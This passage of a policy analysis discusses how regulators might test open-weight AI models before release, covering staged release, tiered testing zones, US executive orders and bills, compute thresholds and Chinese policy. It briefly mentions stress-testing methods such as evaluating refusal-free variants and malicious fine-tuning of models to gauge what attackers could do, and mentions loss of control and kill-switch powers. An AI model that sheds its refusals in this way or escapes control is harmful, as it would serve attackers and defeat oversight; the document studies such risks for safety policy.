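
Developers can reduce this risk by offering a model through their own service before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. That gives testers time to see how people use the model while the developer can still hold the weights back. But testers learn much less about what attackers could do with a modified copy.

A developer might also publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular" training, which aims to keep selected abilities in separate parts of a model so a developer can leave those parts out of the published version. Concordia AI and Z.ai say researchers have demonstrated this separation only at small scale.

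### Reusing the tests built for closed models

Regulators would not have to design all these tests from scratch. The British and American institutes already run the same hacking tests on open and closed models. Closed developers often test a version of their model that doesn't refuse requests, and another company could copy the malicious training OpenAI used to test gpt-oss.

Some of the closed developers' thresholds would also apply to open-weight models. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, depends on how much a model helps novices, regardless of who holds the weights. Because closed models usually develop a dangerous ability first, testers have a few months to work out how to detect it before an open-weight model has it. Tests of filters and account checks would be useful only for closed models.

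The amount of testing required is a bigger obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that there are thousands of open-weight models with many different designs, and that tests involving fine-tuning take a lot of computing power. Regulators would need a way to pick out the few models that require full testing without using much computing power.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, proposes tiers of release, chosen according to a model's demonstrated safety and the risks in context. Concordia AI and Z.ai would scale testing according to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit. A model on par with them would get standardised tests, and one well below them could get simplified tests.

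The results would then place the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as giving access to vetted researchers first or offering the model through an API.
- **Red:** The model has crossed a red line, so the developer suspends the release.

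Basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models saves effort. But as with DeepSeek's tiers, a model with the same abilities would require less testing each time closed models improve. The red lines are absolute, which should limit this problem, but simplified tests might miss that a model has crossed one. Requiring full tests above a fixed level of dangerous ability would be safer.

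Concordia AI and Z.ai also leave out how open release affects loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that it makes this danger worse. Amodei's tests would cover loss of control for every model above the threshold.

The European Union already has rules that cover both kinds of model. According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, developers of the riskiest general-purpose open-weight models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Anyone who modifies such a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risks takes on a provider's duties, but authorities would still have to find that person to enforce them.

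### American policy on open models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a government review of advanced models 30 days before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that participation is voluntary, although an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

The White House finished the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the company has to limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who uses it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models, citing three people familiar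 with the policy.

The exemption may have been temporary. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering adding open-weight models. The next week, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, so the public could not check whether the White House had done so.

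Congress has considered stronger measures. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and fine developers who do not comply at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). In September 2026, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

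A computing threshold treats open and closed models alike in law, but it could miss many open ones. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh of the bill's threshold. Reinforcement learning adds to that total, but distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. A threshold based on ability, as OpenAI proposes, would avoid this problem if regulators had a quick screening test.

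Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The bill would apply to models with the most advanced abilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. If the final version covers only models at that level, it will not apply to most open-weight models, even without a formal exemption.

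In mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. The next month, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Two House bills show that some rules can carry over to open-weight models and others cannot. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. That threshold could apply to any model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against dangerous systems, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch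 Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). A developer could comply by switching off a closed model, but if the model's weights were open, it could switch off only its own service.

### How closed-only rules could favour untested models

A review that delays only closed models gives open-weight models extra time to catch up. On December 3, open-weight models were 93 days behind on Raschka's general measure. If closed developers had released their models 30 days later and nothing else had changed, the gap would have been 63 days. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because open-weight developers would also have to wait another month to distill the closed models. Defenders could use that month to fix flaws if the government gave them early access.

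Customers would also have to choose between closed models that the government had reviewed and open ones that it had not. PYMNTS notes that this difference had started to matter to banks, payment companies and merchants. If the open models are cheaper and almost as good, many customers may choose them, and government review would then cover a smaller share of the AI systems in use.

The incentive for developers is a worse problem. If the rules cover only closed models, a company can avoid them by publishing its model's weights. This matters little while the review is voluntary, since a company can decline to take part. But a mandatory closed-only rule would reward companies for publishing weights, the one form of release they cannot reverse.

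Secrecy puts small developers at a further disadvantage. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the White House framework, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The government has good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers may otherwise train their models on them. But it could still publish the rules for which models need testing and what happens to those that fail.

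### What Beijing might do

The Chinese government could change the supply of open-weight models more than any American law could, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading ones. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing certainly has the power to stop them. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

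In a speech on July 17, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for security and controllability and for better protection against loss of control. Webster therefore disagrees with people who took the speech as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risks. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance Xi's aims. Open releases spread Chinese technology around the world and help startups attract investment, so officials have reasons to allow them.

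Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since the government already monitors online services closely, but he thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could. If he is right, tests showing that Chinese models can attack Chinese networks might do more to persuade Beijing than American appeals for restraint.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. These could lead to shared testing, but the two governments would still have to agree on which models to test and what result should stop a release. Biology may be the easiest place to start, because neither country can be sure of keeping a pandemic out. Agreement on hacking would be harder if both governments want to use models' hacking abilities themselves.

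Testing models before release would not address Amodei's greater worry, that an authoritarian government will use powerful AI for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and never release it.

### Weights published in another country

Without an agreement, the United States cannot make a Chinese company test a model before publishing it. American testers can examine the weights afterwards and warn defenders, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the model's release.

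The government could also order American sites such as Hugging Face to remove a dangerous model. People could still download it from ModelScope, a Chinese site, or get it from anyone who had saved a copy. The government might do more by requiring companies that rent out access to large models to check who their customers are and watch for misuse, because many attackers don't have the hardware to run a large model themselves. Attackers could turn to providers abroad, but some would find that harder or more expensive.

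Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do much less. Amodei points out that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and a criminal willing to break into a hospital's computers is unlikely to obey a rule about which model to use. The ban would instead restrict honest users, including defenders such as Hugging Face. It would also protect American AI companies from competition, which Amodei says has never been his goal.

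Access to American customers might be a better incentive. The government could let American companies host or use a capable foreign model only if its developer had submitted it for testing before publishing the weights. The White House framework has no such incentive. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." Chinese developers may care more about customers. Webster thinks wide use of their models abroad could bring business to China's cloud companies.

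A developer that did not need American customers could ignore the rule, and attackers everywhere could use its model. But the rule could help if it delayed other developers. Suppose two open-weight developers hold back models that would raise attackers' chances of success from 0.4% to 1.0%, and a third publishes an equally capable model four months later. If closed developers also restrict their models during those four months, the delay prevents two successful attacks in the invented example and gives defenders more time to prepare.
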